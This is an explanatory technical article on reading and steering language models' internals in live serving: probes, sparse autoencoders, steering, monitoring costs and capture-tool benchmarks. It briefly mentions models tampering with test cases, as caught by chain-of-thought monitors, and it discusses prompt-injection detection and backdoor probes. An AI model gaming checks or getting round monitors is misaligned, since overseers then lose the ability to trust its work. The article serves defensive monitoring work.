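# Reading and steering AI models' internals in live serving

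## How a served request is processed, and what each layer of monitoring records

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a model computes between its input and its output. Researchers have built interpretability tools for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some tools find meaningful patterns in the numbers a model produces while it processes text, and others alter those numbers to change the model's behaviour. Researchers built most of these tools for offline work, where a scientist loads a private copy of a model, runs chosen texts through it and can wait minutes for a result.

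In commercial use, one copy of a model answers many people at once on expensive hardware, and users notice delays of a fraction of a second. Interpretability tools that work under these conditions could raise an alarm when an answer goes wrong, help an engineer find the cause, or correct the answer during generation. Some companies have started using such tools. Blum, Silberstein and David note in *ORIGAMI* (2026) that Google has put misuse detectors of this kind into user-facing Gemini. How far other companies can do the same depends on how serving software works and on what simpler monitoring already catches.

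### From arrival to released answer

In a hypothetical example, a retailer runs a support assistant on an open-weight model, and a customer asks whether the warranty on a dishwasher covers damage from hard water. The assistant calls a search tool, which returns the correct warranty, which has six sections and doesn't mention water. The application then sends the model a prompt of 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) containing the retailer's standing instructions, the search result and the question. The model replies with 200 tokens of clear, polite English, saying that section 7.4 of the warranty covers hard-water damage for 24 months, though the warranty has no section 7.4. The server attaches its ordinary success code to the reply.

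A serving engine is software that sits between the application and the model and runs the model for many users at once. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. According to *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the engine batches requests, schedules token generation, manages memory and launches kernels, the small GPU programs that do the model's arithmetic.

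The model is a transformer, a stack of layers through which every token passes. A token enters as a vector of numbers. Each layer adds to this vector the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the output of a small feed-forward network, the MLP. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. A model with around eight billion parameters commonly has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, which gives each token 32 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. "Activation" is the broader term for any number the model computes along the way.

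The engine begins with prefill, processing the whole prompt together. Attention computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It then multiplies each token's query by the keys of that token and all earlier ones to get attention scores, which set how much each of those tokens' values contributes to the token's output. In symbols, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. The engine stores the keys and values in GPU memory, in the KV cache, because later tokens will need them. If the example model stores eight keys and eight values per token in each of its 32 layers, with 128 numbers in each key or value and two bytes per number, the cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, or roughly 290 megabytes for the customer's 2,200 tokens. Cache space often limits how many requests a GPU can hold, and any monitoring tool that uses GPU memory leaves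 less for the cache.

Every prompt the assistant sends begins with the retailer's standing instructions, which take up 640 tokens. With prefix caching, the engine reuses the stored keys and values for those tokens and processes only the other 1,360. It computes no new hidden states for the reused tokens, so a monitoring tool has nothing to read there.

Meanwhile, the same GPU may be producing answers for 40 other people. Modern engines use continuous batching, which means they form a new batch at every pass through the model. *The Life of a Request Inside vLLM* explains that this lets a request join after others have started and leave without ending the batch. Blum and colleagues describe how the engine flattens the batch into one table with a row per token. In this example, the table has 1,360 rows from the customer's prompt and one row for each of the 40 others. Engines often split a long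 prompt over several passes, in which case each table holds only part of it. The rows aren't labeled by request, so a tool that scores or alters one customer's request needs the engine's own records to find the right rows at every pass.

After prefill, the engine generates the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. It multiplies the last token's final hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, which gives a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the engine draws a token from them. That token becomes the next input, and the cycle repeats until the engine draws an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

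Each decode pass involves little arithmetic per request, so the time the CPU needs to launch hundreds of kernels would take up much of the pass. Engines avoid most of this overhead with CUDA graphs, which record the sequence of GPU operations once for each of a fixed set of batch sizes and then replay it without the CPU launching each kernel. A batch of 41 requests, for example, might be padded to 48 and use the recording for that size. Tensor shapes and memory addresses are fixed in each recording. Laboratory tools tend to break during replay because they usually attach a Python function to a layer, and no Python runs then.

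FlashAttention also makes attention scores hard to record. Without caching, a 2,000-token prompt produces about two million scores per head (one of several parallel attention computations) in every layer. FlashAttention computes them in small tiles inside the chip's fast memory and keeps only running totals, so the scores never reach the GPU's main memory. vLLM and SGLang use kernels of this type by default. Yu and colleagues therefore mark attention scores as inaccessible to their capture tool unless someone modifies the kernel. Hidden states are easier to capture because the engine already writes them to main memory.

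The engine can release each token as it appears or hold the answer back until it is complete. Operators track the delay mainly as time to first token, which runs from the request's arrival to the first token of the answer, and inter-token latency, the gap between successive tokens. Some papers report the closely related time per output token. Suppose the customer waits 0.5 seconds for the first token and 25 milliseconds for each of the other 199. The answer takes 5.5 seconds, but the customer can start reading after half a second. A check that adds 2 milliseconds to every token raises the total to 5.9 seconds, and few customers would notice. A check that needs the finished answer and takes 0.4 seconds to judge it also raises the total to 5.9 seconds, but the customer sees nothing until then.

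### The invented answer in metrics and traces

Infrastructure metrics are the oldest layer of monitoring and the one every operator has. vLLM's *Production Metrics* page lists, among others, the number of requests running and waiting, the reason they wait, and histograms of total and inter-token latency. vLLM's reference dashboard also plots time to first token, the share of the KV cache in use, and the number of successful requests. All of these look normal for the warranty answer, which is counted as a successful request. The histograms also pool all requests, so an operator could not trace them back to this customer.

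*AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026), a survey comparing five research projects, calls such metrics "necessary but insufficient" for language models and gives fluent, well-formed, false output as a leading example of what they miss. The survey also reports that fragmented GPU memory can make a server drop requests occasionally while its standard health checks still pass. One of the five projects, TRUFFLD, records events from the serving engine down to single GPU kernels. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model running across several machines, it located abnormal steps almost perfectly. This kind of tracing would find a slow kernel, but not the problem in section 7.4, where the kernels ran on time and computed correctly.

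Traces record individual requests. A trace consists of spans, each a timed record of one operation, such as a call to the model or to a search tool. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises such records for software in general, has drafted a common vocabulary for generative AI. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the warranty request would leave something like this:

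| Field | Value for the warranty answer |
|---|---|
| Operation | chat |
| Error type | absent, because the call did not end in an error |
| Finish reason | stop |
| Input tokens | 2,000, of which 640 from a cache |
| Output tokens | 200 |
| Prompt and answer | absent unless the operator opts in |
| Tool name | search_warranty |
| Tool arguments and result | absent unless the operator opts in |

A correct answer of the same length would leave the same record. OpenTelemetry deliberately omits content because it treats prompts and outputs as sensitive and bulky. Where data volume or sensitivity is a concern, it recommends that production systems store them separately and put references on the spans. If the retailer has done this, an engineer can read the search result next to the answer and see that the search worked and the model went beyond the result, which rules out a failed search, a common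 cause. Someone still has to open the trace to see this, because nothing in it raises an alarm.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics*, which include server-side time to first token and time per output token, are not yet settled. They have the status "Development", as do the span conventions. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved this work to its own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The fields for a model call don't include token probabilities, hidden states or probe scores. The closest equivalent is an evaluation event, which can hold a grader's verdict and which Greptime (2026), a database vendor, dates to release 1.38 in its version history. An operator could presumably put a score from the model's internals there too.

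### Graders and token probabilities

A grader is a second check that reads the text. It is often another language model instructed to score the answer, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. Given the question, the answer and the warranty document, a competent grader should detect that the document stops at section six. Without the document, it has little basis for finding the error, since many warranties do have a section 7.4. Live monitoring often lacks such reference material. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists missing ground truth among the main barriers to checking whether a deployed system still works, and cites research that finds correct labels "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. A large grader is also expensive to run on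 every answer, so an operator may check only a sample, which may not include the customer's request.

Some models reason in ordinary language before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. A grader that reads it may find a line such as "the document does not mention water", which would show that a warranty clause about water in the answer was invented. Sisodia summarises work at OpenAI in which monitors with access to the chain of thought clearly outperformed monitors that saw only the model's actions in nearly all settings, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Those tests concerned misbehaviour such as tampering with test cases, whereas a model that invents a warranty clause may simply include the invention in its reasoning.

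Recording token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, since the engine calculates them anyway. At the start of the section number, the model might give "7" a probability of 0.3, with other digits close behind, whereas a number copied from the document would get 0.98. The low probability is a warning sign, but operators can miss it if they average over the whole answer. If 197 of the answer's tokens have probability 0.9 and three have 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.885, compared with 0.9 if every token had probability 0.9. Low probability also doesn't always indicate an error, since two equally good wordings can split the probability between them, and a model can assign 0.98 to a falsehood.

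Developers can train a model to report its confidence more accurately. Sisodia's survey covers one such method, RLCR, from Damani and colleagues at MIT. The model ends its reasoning with a stated confidence q between 0 and 1, and training gives it a reward of 1 − (q − 1)² when the answer is right and −q² when it is wrong. A wrong answer receives −0.81 at q = 0.9 but only −0.09 at q = 0.3. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several documents, RLCR cut expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 without loss of accuracy. This error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right. With such a model, the retailer could send every answer below some q to a person. But the method requires retraining the model, and a model that is well calibrated on average can still make a confident mistake about a particular dishwasher.

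### Probes, autoencoders, lenses and steering

The remaining layer is the activations. The argument for reading them is that a model's hidden states sometimes contain information that its answer contradicts. Sisodia describes probes by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt that decode simple statements, such as "Greg works as a nurse", from hidden states. The decoded statements matched the input more faithfully than the model's output did under prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in the input), under a planted backdoor and in a test of gender bias.

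A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on hidden states to detect one property. The simplest kind computes a score, p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If w·h + b is 2, p is 0.88. Reading internals this way can take little compute, because the probe does one multiplication per number in h. It returns only the score, without an explanation. On the warranty answer, the score from a probe for unsupported claims might stay low through the polite opening and jump at "7.4".

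A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a broader view by rewriting the hidden state h as a list of perhaps 65,000 features, f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), all but a few dozen of which are zero. A second matrix approximately reconstructs the hidden state from these features as h ≈ W₂f + b₂. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For the warranty answer, an engineer might find that a feature for legal clause numbers was active and one for quotation from a document was not, which would be worth investigating but would not prove how the error arose.

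A lens applies the model's final step at an earlier layer. The logit lens computes softmax(W_U·norm(h)), where h comes from an intermediate layer, norm is the model's last rescaling step and W_U is the matrix that normally produces the logits. The result shows which next tokens would be most likely if the model stopped at that layer. If the leading token just before the assistant commits to an answer is "not" at layer 20 and "covered" at layer 31, an engineer would concentrate on the layers in between.

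Steering changes a model's internals, whereas the other tools only read them. In its basic form, it replaces the hidden state h with h + αv, where v is a direction representing some behaviour and α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to subtract the average hidden state on prompts without the behaviour from the average on prompts with it. Steering can also depend on a reading. In an example from Blum and colleagues, the program compares the hidden state at layer 12 with a stored "condition" vector and, if the similarity passes a threshold, adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23. Their table lists ten representative methods drawn from a review of 20 papers. Three only read the internals, four always change them, and three change them only when a condition is met. Only one of the ten needs attention scores.

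Monitoring internals could also miss a false answer in the warranty case. If the search had returned an outdated warranty that did contain a section 7.4, the answer would have matched its source, and a probe for unsupported claims should not flag it, even though the customer would still get false information. A falsehood the model learned in training may also look much like a fact in the hidden states. Reading internals requires access to the running model, which a company that rents one through another firm's interface does not normally have.

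### Joining the layers

Each layer records part of the warranty failure, and an engineer would want to see the parts together. Sisodia arranges the field in five layers (model internals, stated confidence, behaviour, operational metrics and logs, and low-level tracing) and calls the link between model-level signals and infrastructure signals "the defining open problem for the field". The survey gives the example of a model that reports low confidence, either because the question is hard or because pressure on GPU memory is forcing entries out of the KV cache. The example isn't ideal, since an engine normally recomputes evicted entries, which takes time but should barely affect the answer. A better example is a new kernel that introduces a rounding error. Probe alarms might double only on the servers that run it, while delay and error counts would look normal and an average over all servers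 would dilute the rise. To spot the pattern, an operator has to store each probe score with a request identifier, a server name and a software version.

Sisodia's claim that no existing system makes such connections rests on five papers and Sisodia's own tool for querying metrics, so it is better evidence that the topic is neglected than that no such system exists. The NIST report draws on a broader and different kind of evidence, combining a review of 87 papers with three workshops held in April and May 2025 for about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It groups the workshop findings into six kinds of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The warranty answer passes operational monitoring but fails functionality monitoring. Participants also complained that logs were scattered across distributed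 infrastructure. This makes it hard to build the connections Sisodia describes, because the probe score, the trace and the GPU metrics may sit in three systems with no common key.

Rao and colleagues also name a "lack of direct visibility into model properties" as a gap across all six kinds. Their support for the part about internals is fairly thin. They cite a consensus that rigorous evaluation requires access to a model's internals, but it comes from a paper about testing before release, which they extend to deployed systems. Their interpretability example concerns chains of thought, which are text. The report does document demand for this visibility, and one participant asked whether, after harm, there is "some way to backtrack". It doesn't test whether activations would provide one.

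### Offline analysis, asynchronous checks and in-path checks

The same probe can serve as a research tool or a safety barrier, depending on when its result arrives. Offline analysis takes place away from live traffic. After the customer complains, an engineer runs the stored prompt through a separate copy of the model with every available tool attached, and can spend hours on the analysis. This requires that the retailer stored the prompt, which OpenTelemetry does not do by default, and that the copy makes the same mistake. The copy may behave differently because the engine usually draws tokens at random, and rounding can vary slightly with the other requests in a batch.

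An asynchronous check runs during or after generation without delaying the answer. DMI-Lib, a system built by Yu and colleagues, works this way. It copies hidden states into a buffer on the GPU, and a separate process moves them to the CPU while the model keeps running. A fast asynchronous check can finish while the answer is still streaming, and Yu and colleagues suggest that operators use such signals to cut off malicious exchanges early. In the warranty case, the alarm might come a second after the customer has read "7.4", but the retailer could still send a correction.

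An in-path check finishes before the engine releases the next token or the answer, so the retailer could withhold the clause number, trigger another search or route the customer to a person. However, the check's running time adds directly to the delay, and if the check hangs, the answer may hang too. Conditional steering has the tightest deadline, because a reading at layer 12 has to be available when the same pass reaches layer 15, before that pass produces a token.

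How much a late alarm matters depends on whether the operator can undo the output. The operator can correct a wrong sentence afterwards, but if the model controls tools and outputs a command to delete a customer's account, the alarm has to arrive before the command runs.

### Detection rates and false alarms

A check returns a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which that score counts as an alarm. Suppose a probe scores eight answers. Three contain invented content and score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, while five are sound and score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.6, the probe flags two of the three answers with invented content, a true positive rate of 67%. It also flags one of the five sound answers, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, is 20%.

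AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a check's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The three inventions and five sound answers form 15 such pairs. The invention with score 0.9 scores higher than all five sound answers, the one with 0.7 scores higher than four, and the one with 0.4 scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 12/15, or 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

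AUROC makes checks easy to compare, but it can mislead anyone who has to run one, because live traffic is mostly harmless. If the assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, 100 of which contain fabrications, a check that catches 90% of those at a false positive rate of 1% raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and the same detection rate, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be correct. Two checks with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates at low false positive rates, so a published AUROC is of little use to an operator unless it comes with the detection rate at a low false positive rate.

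One way to use an imperfect check is in a cascade, where a check that takes little compute covers all traffic and passes only the suspicious or uncertain cases to one that takes more. The retailer could send the 1,089 flagged answers, each with its warranty document, to a large grader. The grader would process about 1.1% of the day's answers, but it would not receive the ten inventions that the first check missed.

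## What calculation says a check on internals should cost

An operator can estimate the overhead of a check before building it, because a model's dimensions determine how much arithmetic each token needs and how many bytes its hidden states take up. The example here is Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook, gives the dimensions of Llama 3 at this size: 80 layers, hidden states of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The model is dense, so every token uses all the parameters in every layer. Each number takes two bytes. Figures without a named source are calculated from these dimensions, not measured.

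### Computation per token

Nearly all of a model's parameters are in matrices. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) derives this rule and adds a term for attention, which compares tokens with each other without using parameters. For the example model, 2N is 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

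McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on this model to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They estimate the compute needed to process S tokens as 1.4 × 10¹¹ × S + 1,310,720 × S², where the second term is for attention. Attention adds about 1% at 1,000 tokens and 4% at 4,000. Their datasets contain nothing longer than that, so they ignore the attention term. It would equal the first term at around 107,000 tokens.

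A linear probe on a hidden state of 8,192 numbers takes 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations, about 8.5 million times fewer than the forward pass. An SAE encoder repeats this calculation for every feature in its dictionary, so one with 65,536 features takes 2 × 8,192 × 65,536, or about 1.1 × 10⁹ operations. A logit lens takes even more, because it multiplies the hidden state by the vocabulary matrix, which is larger than the encoder's matrix. Adding a steering vector takes about as many operations as a linear probe.

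| Check on the 70-billion-parameter model | Operations per token | Share of the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 1.6 × 10⁴ | 0.00001% |
| Linear probes, all 80 layers | 1.3 × 10⁶ | 0.001% |
| SAE encoder, one layer | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 0.8% |
| Logit lens, one layer | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 1.5% |
| Separate 8-billion-parameter monitor | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 11% |
| SAE encoders, all 80 layers | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 61% |
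| Separate 70-billion-parameter monitor | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 100% |
| Logit lens, all 80 layers | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 120% |

McKenzie and colleagues claim that a probe needs "six orders-of-magnitude" less computation than a monitor of around eight billion parameters. Their table lists 16,384 operations per token for the attention probe, the type they favour. Their own counting rule gives 32,768, because the probe computes one sum for each token's score and another for how much that token should count. The difference hardly matters, since the monitor needs 16 billion operations per token.

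A separate monitor has to process the whole conversation again. McKenzie and colleagues note that a monitor using the same 70-billion-parameter model might avoid much of this work by reusing the KV cache if the conversation keeps its original format and the monitoring question is placed at the end. They don't know how this change would affect accuracy. An operator can also send the monitor less traffic. In a cascade that passes on 5% of conversations, the smaller monitor would add about 0.6% to the average bill.

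The probe figures assume, as McKenzie and colleagues state, that the hidden states are already available without extra computation. This is reasonable for a company that serves the model itself, except for tokens reused through prefix caching. Recomputing the hidden states of the 640 tokens of standing instructions in the warranty example would take 9 × 10¹³ operations on the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with about 10⁷ for the probe itself. The company can avoid this by running the probe on the instructions once and storing its partial sums with the cached prefix. The sums remain valid because later tokens don't affect the hidden states of earlier ones.

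The percentages would also change for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it had the same hidden size but used 10 billion parameters per token, the SAE encoder would use about 5% as much compute as a forward pass, instead of 0.8%.

### From operations to time

Operation counts are a poor guide to delay during decode, when the GPU spends most of its time reading weights from memory. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100, a common data-centre GPU, lists a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. It also lists 1,979 trillion two-byte operations per second for sparse matrices, and the dense rate is half that. The example model's weights take up 140 GB, so four H100s need at least 10 milliseconds to read them for each decode pass, while the arithmetic for a batch of 50 tokens would take less than 2 milliseconds.

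For decode, then, the bytes of weights an SAE adds are a better measure of its overhead. The encoder is 1.07 GB in two-byte numbers, again 0.8% of the model's 140 GB. This assumes that the four GPUs split the encoder as they split the model. If every GPU holds a full copy, each one reads 1.07 GB on top of its 35 GB share of the model, and the overhead rises to 3%.

A separate monitor benefits from the same effect because it reads a finished conversation in one prefill, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units much busier than decode does. The monitor's share of GPU time could therefore be well below 11% when the main model spends most of its time decoding.

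### Moving hidden states off the GPU

Many monitoring designs copy hidden states to the CPU and analyse them there. For one token, the hidden state from one layer takes up 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or 16 KB, and those from all 80 layers take up 1.3 MB. An exchange of 1,000 tokens, whose text fits in a few kilobytes, therefore produces 16 MB from one layer or 1.3 GB from all of them. Attention scores take up even more space. With 64 heads in each of 80 layers, a 2,000-token prompt would produce about 20 GB of them.

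If 50 users each receive a token every 25 milliseconds, the server decodes 2,000 tokens per second. Exporting one layer's activations at that rate requires 33 MB per second, and exporting all layers' requires 2.6 GB per second. Prefill requires more bandwidth because the engine processes many prompt tokens at once. At 20,000 prompt tokens per second, one layer produces 0.33 GB per second and all layers produce 26 GB per second.

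This data normally travels over PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of the server. HotHardware's *PCI Express 4.0 Specs Released Doubling Bi-Directional Bandwidth To 64GB/s* gives about 64 GB per second for a full-width PCIe 4.0 link, counting both directions. Export only uses the GPU-to-CPU direction, which has a nominal capacity of 32 GB per second, and real transfers are slower. All-layer export during prefill would use more than 80% of that nominal capacity. *PCI-SIG Finalizes PCIe 5.0 Specification* (Smith, 2019) reports that PCIe 5.0 doubles the bandwidth. The H100 datasheet's 128 GB per second also counts both directions, so an exporter on that GPU has at most 64 GB per second. NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chip has a much faster CPU-GPU connection, listed at 900 GB per second in total.

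The comparison with a single link is a little pessimistic. Prefilling 20,000 tokens per second would take about 70% of the peak arithmetic of four H100s, and each GPU has its own link. Yu and colleagues run a separate export path on every GPU so the GPUs don't have to coordinate. If each of the four sends a quarter of every hidden state, each link carries only 6.6 GB per second. But engines often split each layer's matrices across GPUs in a way that leaves every GPU with a full copy of the hidden state. A tool that exported every copy would then send the same 26 GB per second over each of the four links.

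When a tool captures data faster than the link can carry it, the excess builds up in GPU memory. Suppose the link sustains 22 GB per second while the model produces 26 GB per second. A 2 GB buffer would fill in about half a second, after which the engine would have to wait or the tool would have to discard data. As Yu and colleagues note, a larger buffer can absorb a burst but only delays the problem under sustained load.

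Storage is a separate limit. A server processing 2,000 tokens per second around the clock produces 2.8 TB of activations per day from one layer and 226 TB from all layers. McKenzie and colleagues paid less than $10 a month to store 414 GB of datasets and activations. At a similar rate, storing one day of the server's all-layer data would cost around $5,000 a month.

### SAE weights and the KV cache

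A check that stays on the GPU avoids the link but may need memory that the engine would otherwise use for the KV cache. The number of requests a server can hold at once is roughly

R = (G − W − A) / (k × T)

where G is the GPU memory available to the engine, W the model's weights, A the memory used by the check, k the cache size per token and T the number of tokens each request has in the cache. The example model's keys and values are the same size as those of the 32-layer model in the previous section, so with 80 layers k is 327,680 bytes.

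A linear probe's weights take up 16 KB, a twentieth of the cache for one token. SAEs are much larger. The interpretability company Goodfire published one for layer 50 of the example model, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, as a 4.3 GB file, which matches the size of an encoder and a decoder for 65,536 features in four-byte numbers. In two-byte numbers they would take up 2.1 GB, enough to cache about 6,600 tokens, or three conversations the length of the warranty exchange. At that precision, SAEs of this size for all 80 layers would need 172 GB, more than the model itself.

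The formula can be checked against a test by Blum and colleagues, who ran a Llama model with the same dimensions on four 80 GB GPUs, with five SAEs that took up 11.5 GB on each GPU. If the engine reserves a tenth of each GPU for other purposes and the model's weights take up 35 GB, each GPU has 37 GB left for the cache without the SAEs and 25.5 GB with them. Each request had a prompt of about 6,000 tokens and an answer of the same length, so halfway through its answer it held 9,000 tokens, or 2.9 GB of cache across the four GPUs. The formula gives 50 simultaneous requests without the SAEs and 35 with them, and the test showed about 50 and 35. The match is partly luck, because the reserve and the average length are rough assumptions, but it suggests that the drop is mostly due to the reduced cache space.

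The engine reads more data per token when it holds fewer requests. Each decode pass reads all 140 GB of weights, however many requests share it, which comes to 2.8 GB per token with 50 requests and 4 GB with 35.

An operator can often avoid loading the whole SAE. Reading features requires only the encoder, which halves the memory. In a basic ReLU SAE, the GPU can also compute each feature independently. If engineers have already identified 100 features worth watching, they can keep just those 100 rows of the encoder, which take up 1.6 MB and require as much computation as 100 linear probes. This wouldn't work for SAE variants that keep only the strongest features for each token, since the GPU must compute every feature to find the strongest. Keeping only selected rows also prevents the operator from noticing unexpected features.

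### Computing on the GPU and exporting scores

The figures for computation and data suggest that a check should run on the GPU and export only its result. At 20,000 tokens per second, exporting one two-byte score per token takes 40 KB per second, compared with 26 GB per second for the hidden states from all layers. Reading those hidden states from the GPU's own memory uses less than 1% of an H100's memory bandwidth. Blum and colleagues follow this rule in ORIGAMI, where scores leave the GPU as a few bytes per request at a point when the engine already synchronises with the CPU.

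SAE features are a useful compromise when a single score gives too little information. Goodfire reports an L0 of 121 for its SAE, meaning that about 121 features are active for a typical token. Storing each feature's index in two bytes and its strength in another two takes 484 bytes per token, 34 times less than the hidden state. The server in the example would produce 84 GB of feature data per day, which is manageable.

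Engineers who export only scores can't apply a new probe to them later, but they could also store the text and run it through the model again when they need the hidden states. For a 1,000-token exchange, this would take less than a tenth of a second on four H100s at half their peak speed, so it makes little sense to store 1.3 GB of hidden states for every exchange. Rounding may make the rerun differ slightly from the original, so an operator who needs exact values could export raw hidden states for a small sample of requests.

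### Costs that the calculation leaves out

Starting a probe can take far longer than doing its arithmetic. Each check usually adds at least one kernel, and even a tiny kernel occupies the GPU for a few microseconds. If each takes 3 microseconds, separate probes on all 80 layers add 0.24 milliseconds to a 10-millisecond decode pass, a 2.4% slowdown from checks that account for 0.001% of the operations. Storing the hidden states in a buffer and scoring them all with one kernel at the end would avoid most of the slowdown, but the scores would arrive too late to steer the same pass.

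Synchronisation can add more delay. The GPU sits idle if it can't start the next pass until the CPU has received and approved a score. A gap of half a millisecond would add 5% to the time per token for the whole batch, including unchecked requests.

A check may also prevent optimisations that the engine relies on. Compilers speed up models by fusing neighbouring operations into one kernel, which keeps intermediate results on the chip. Yu and colleagues explain that capturing the result between two such operations forces the GPU to write it to main memory and stops the compiler from fusing them. The slowdown depends on where and how the check attaches. Reading a hidden state that the engine already writes to memory may add almost no time, but attaching a Python function to the same layer can stop the engine from using CUDA graphs and slow down the entire pass.

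## Benchmarks of copying internal states out of a running engine

Researchers who read hidden states from a running model often see large delays, although by calculation the reads should barely slow it down. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) tracks how hidden states change as models reason. Its most compute-intensive step was saving hidden states during decoding, and the full set of runs took several weeks to months. The project stored about 3 TB of data, which a PCIe 4.0 link could carry in under two minutes at its nominal speed, so bandwidth was probably not the bottleneck. Systems benchmarks can locate such delays by timing the same model with and without capture.

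### Python callbacks and synchronous copies

Most open models run on PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. PyTorch represents each layer, and each part of a layer, as a module. A researcher can register a forward hook on any module. The hook is a Python function that PyTorch calls with the module's output every time the module runs. A typical hook copies the output to the CPU and saves it.

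CUDA graph replay runs no Python, so an operator who wants a Python hook to run on users' requests has to turn the graphs off and accept slower passes. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of vLLM's startup, explains that vLLM records the graphs during a dummy pass at startup, so a capture tool must be in place by then to work during replay.

Copying to the CPU causes a separate delay. The simplest copy is synchronous, meaning the CPU launches no further kernels until the data arrives, so the GPU runs out of work. With hooks on 32 layers, this happens 32 times in every pass.

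Yu and colleagues measured the two effects on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They timed a prefill pass over 64 prompts of 128 tokens each, followed by ten decode passes. They compared each capture method with a baseline that ran without capture in Hugging Face Transformers, a popular library for running open models.

| Capture method | Main source of delay | Overhead in prefill | Overhead in decode |
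|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's built-in output of hidden states and logits | Synchronous copies | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| DMI-Lib without its GPU buffer | Python callbacks | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| PyTorch forward hooks | Both | 114.4% | 116.7% |
| DMI-Lib | Neither | 1.4% | 5.1% |

Synchronous copies slow prefill the most, because a prefill pass processes 8,192 tokens, compared with 64 in a decode pass, and so produces 128 times as many hidden states. Python callbacks slow decode more than prefill, because the GPU finishes each decode kernel quickly and the CPU has trouble keeping up. An operator who only screens prompts should therefore fix the copies first, while one who monitors answers token by token also has to remove the callbacks.

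### Existing capture tools

NNsight is a Python library for research on model internals. A researcher writes ordinary code that names the values to save or change, and NNsight turns that code into a graph of operations that it applies while the model runs. It can access values at many more points in the model than Hugging Face's built-in output can, but it was the slowest method in both of Yu and colleagues' offline comparisons.

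TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving engine, has a debug output that returns chosen internal tensors. Yu and colleagues used it to copy every layer's hidden states to the CPU after each step. At one request per second, Qwen3-4B took 9.3 milliseconds per output token, compared with 4.5 milliseconds on vLLM without capture. The engines themselves may run at different speeds, so this comparison doesn't isolate the slowdown caused by the debug output.

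vLLM Hook is an open-source plug-in from IBM. In passive mode it captures internal values and leaves generation alone, and in active mode it changes them, for example by adding a steering vector. A component called a worker captures or changes the values inside the engine. After the forward pass, an optional analyzer turns captured values into a result, such as a risk score. A configuration file tells the worker which layers, attention heads and token positions to use.

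One of the plug-in's passive checks tests for prompt injection. Its configuration for Granite 3.1 8B, an IBM model, lists 41 attention heads in 13 layers. The worker saves their keys and the query of the last prompt token, and the analyzer recomputes how much attention those heads gave to the operator's instructions. Low attention to the instructions suggests that other text in the prompt has displaced them. The analyzer has to recompute the attention scores because FlashAttention never stores them. For a 2,000-token prompt, it needs only 82,000 scores across the 41 heads, compared with about two million for a single head's full set.

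Yu and colleagues tested version 0 of the plug-in while capturing hidden states from every layer. At one request per second, they report a median time to first token 10 to 15 times that of vLLM without capture, and a time per output token five to eight times as long. They attribute the slowdown to a synchronous copy at every hook and the loss of CUDA graphs. The median times to first token were 152–252 milliseconds with the plug-in and 12–34 milliseconds without it. These ranges don't quite fit the reported multiple, because 252 milliseconds is only 7.4 times the longest baseline, 34 milliseconds. Version 0 was still far too slow for capturing every layer, even on a nearly idle server.

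That result doesn't apply to the current design. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that records capture and steering operations in the CUDA graphs by default and writes captured values to fixed buffers. The paper claims a "small decoding overhead" but gives no figure. It also advises developers to hook as few internal states as possible, whereas Yu and colleagues hooked every layer. According to IBM's *vLLM Hook* repository, latency doesn't grow with prompt length when the plug-in captures only the last token.

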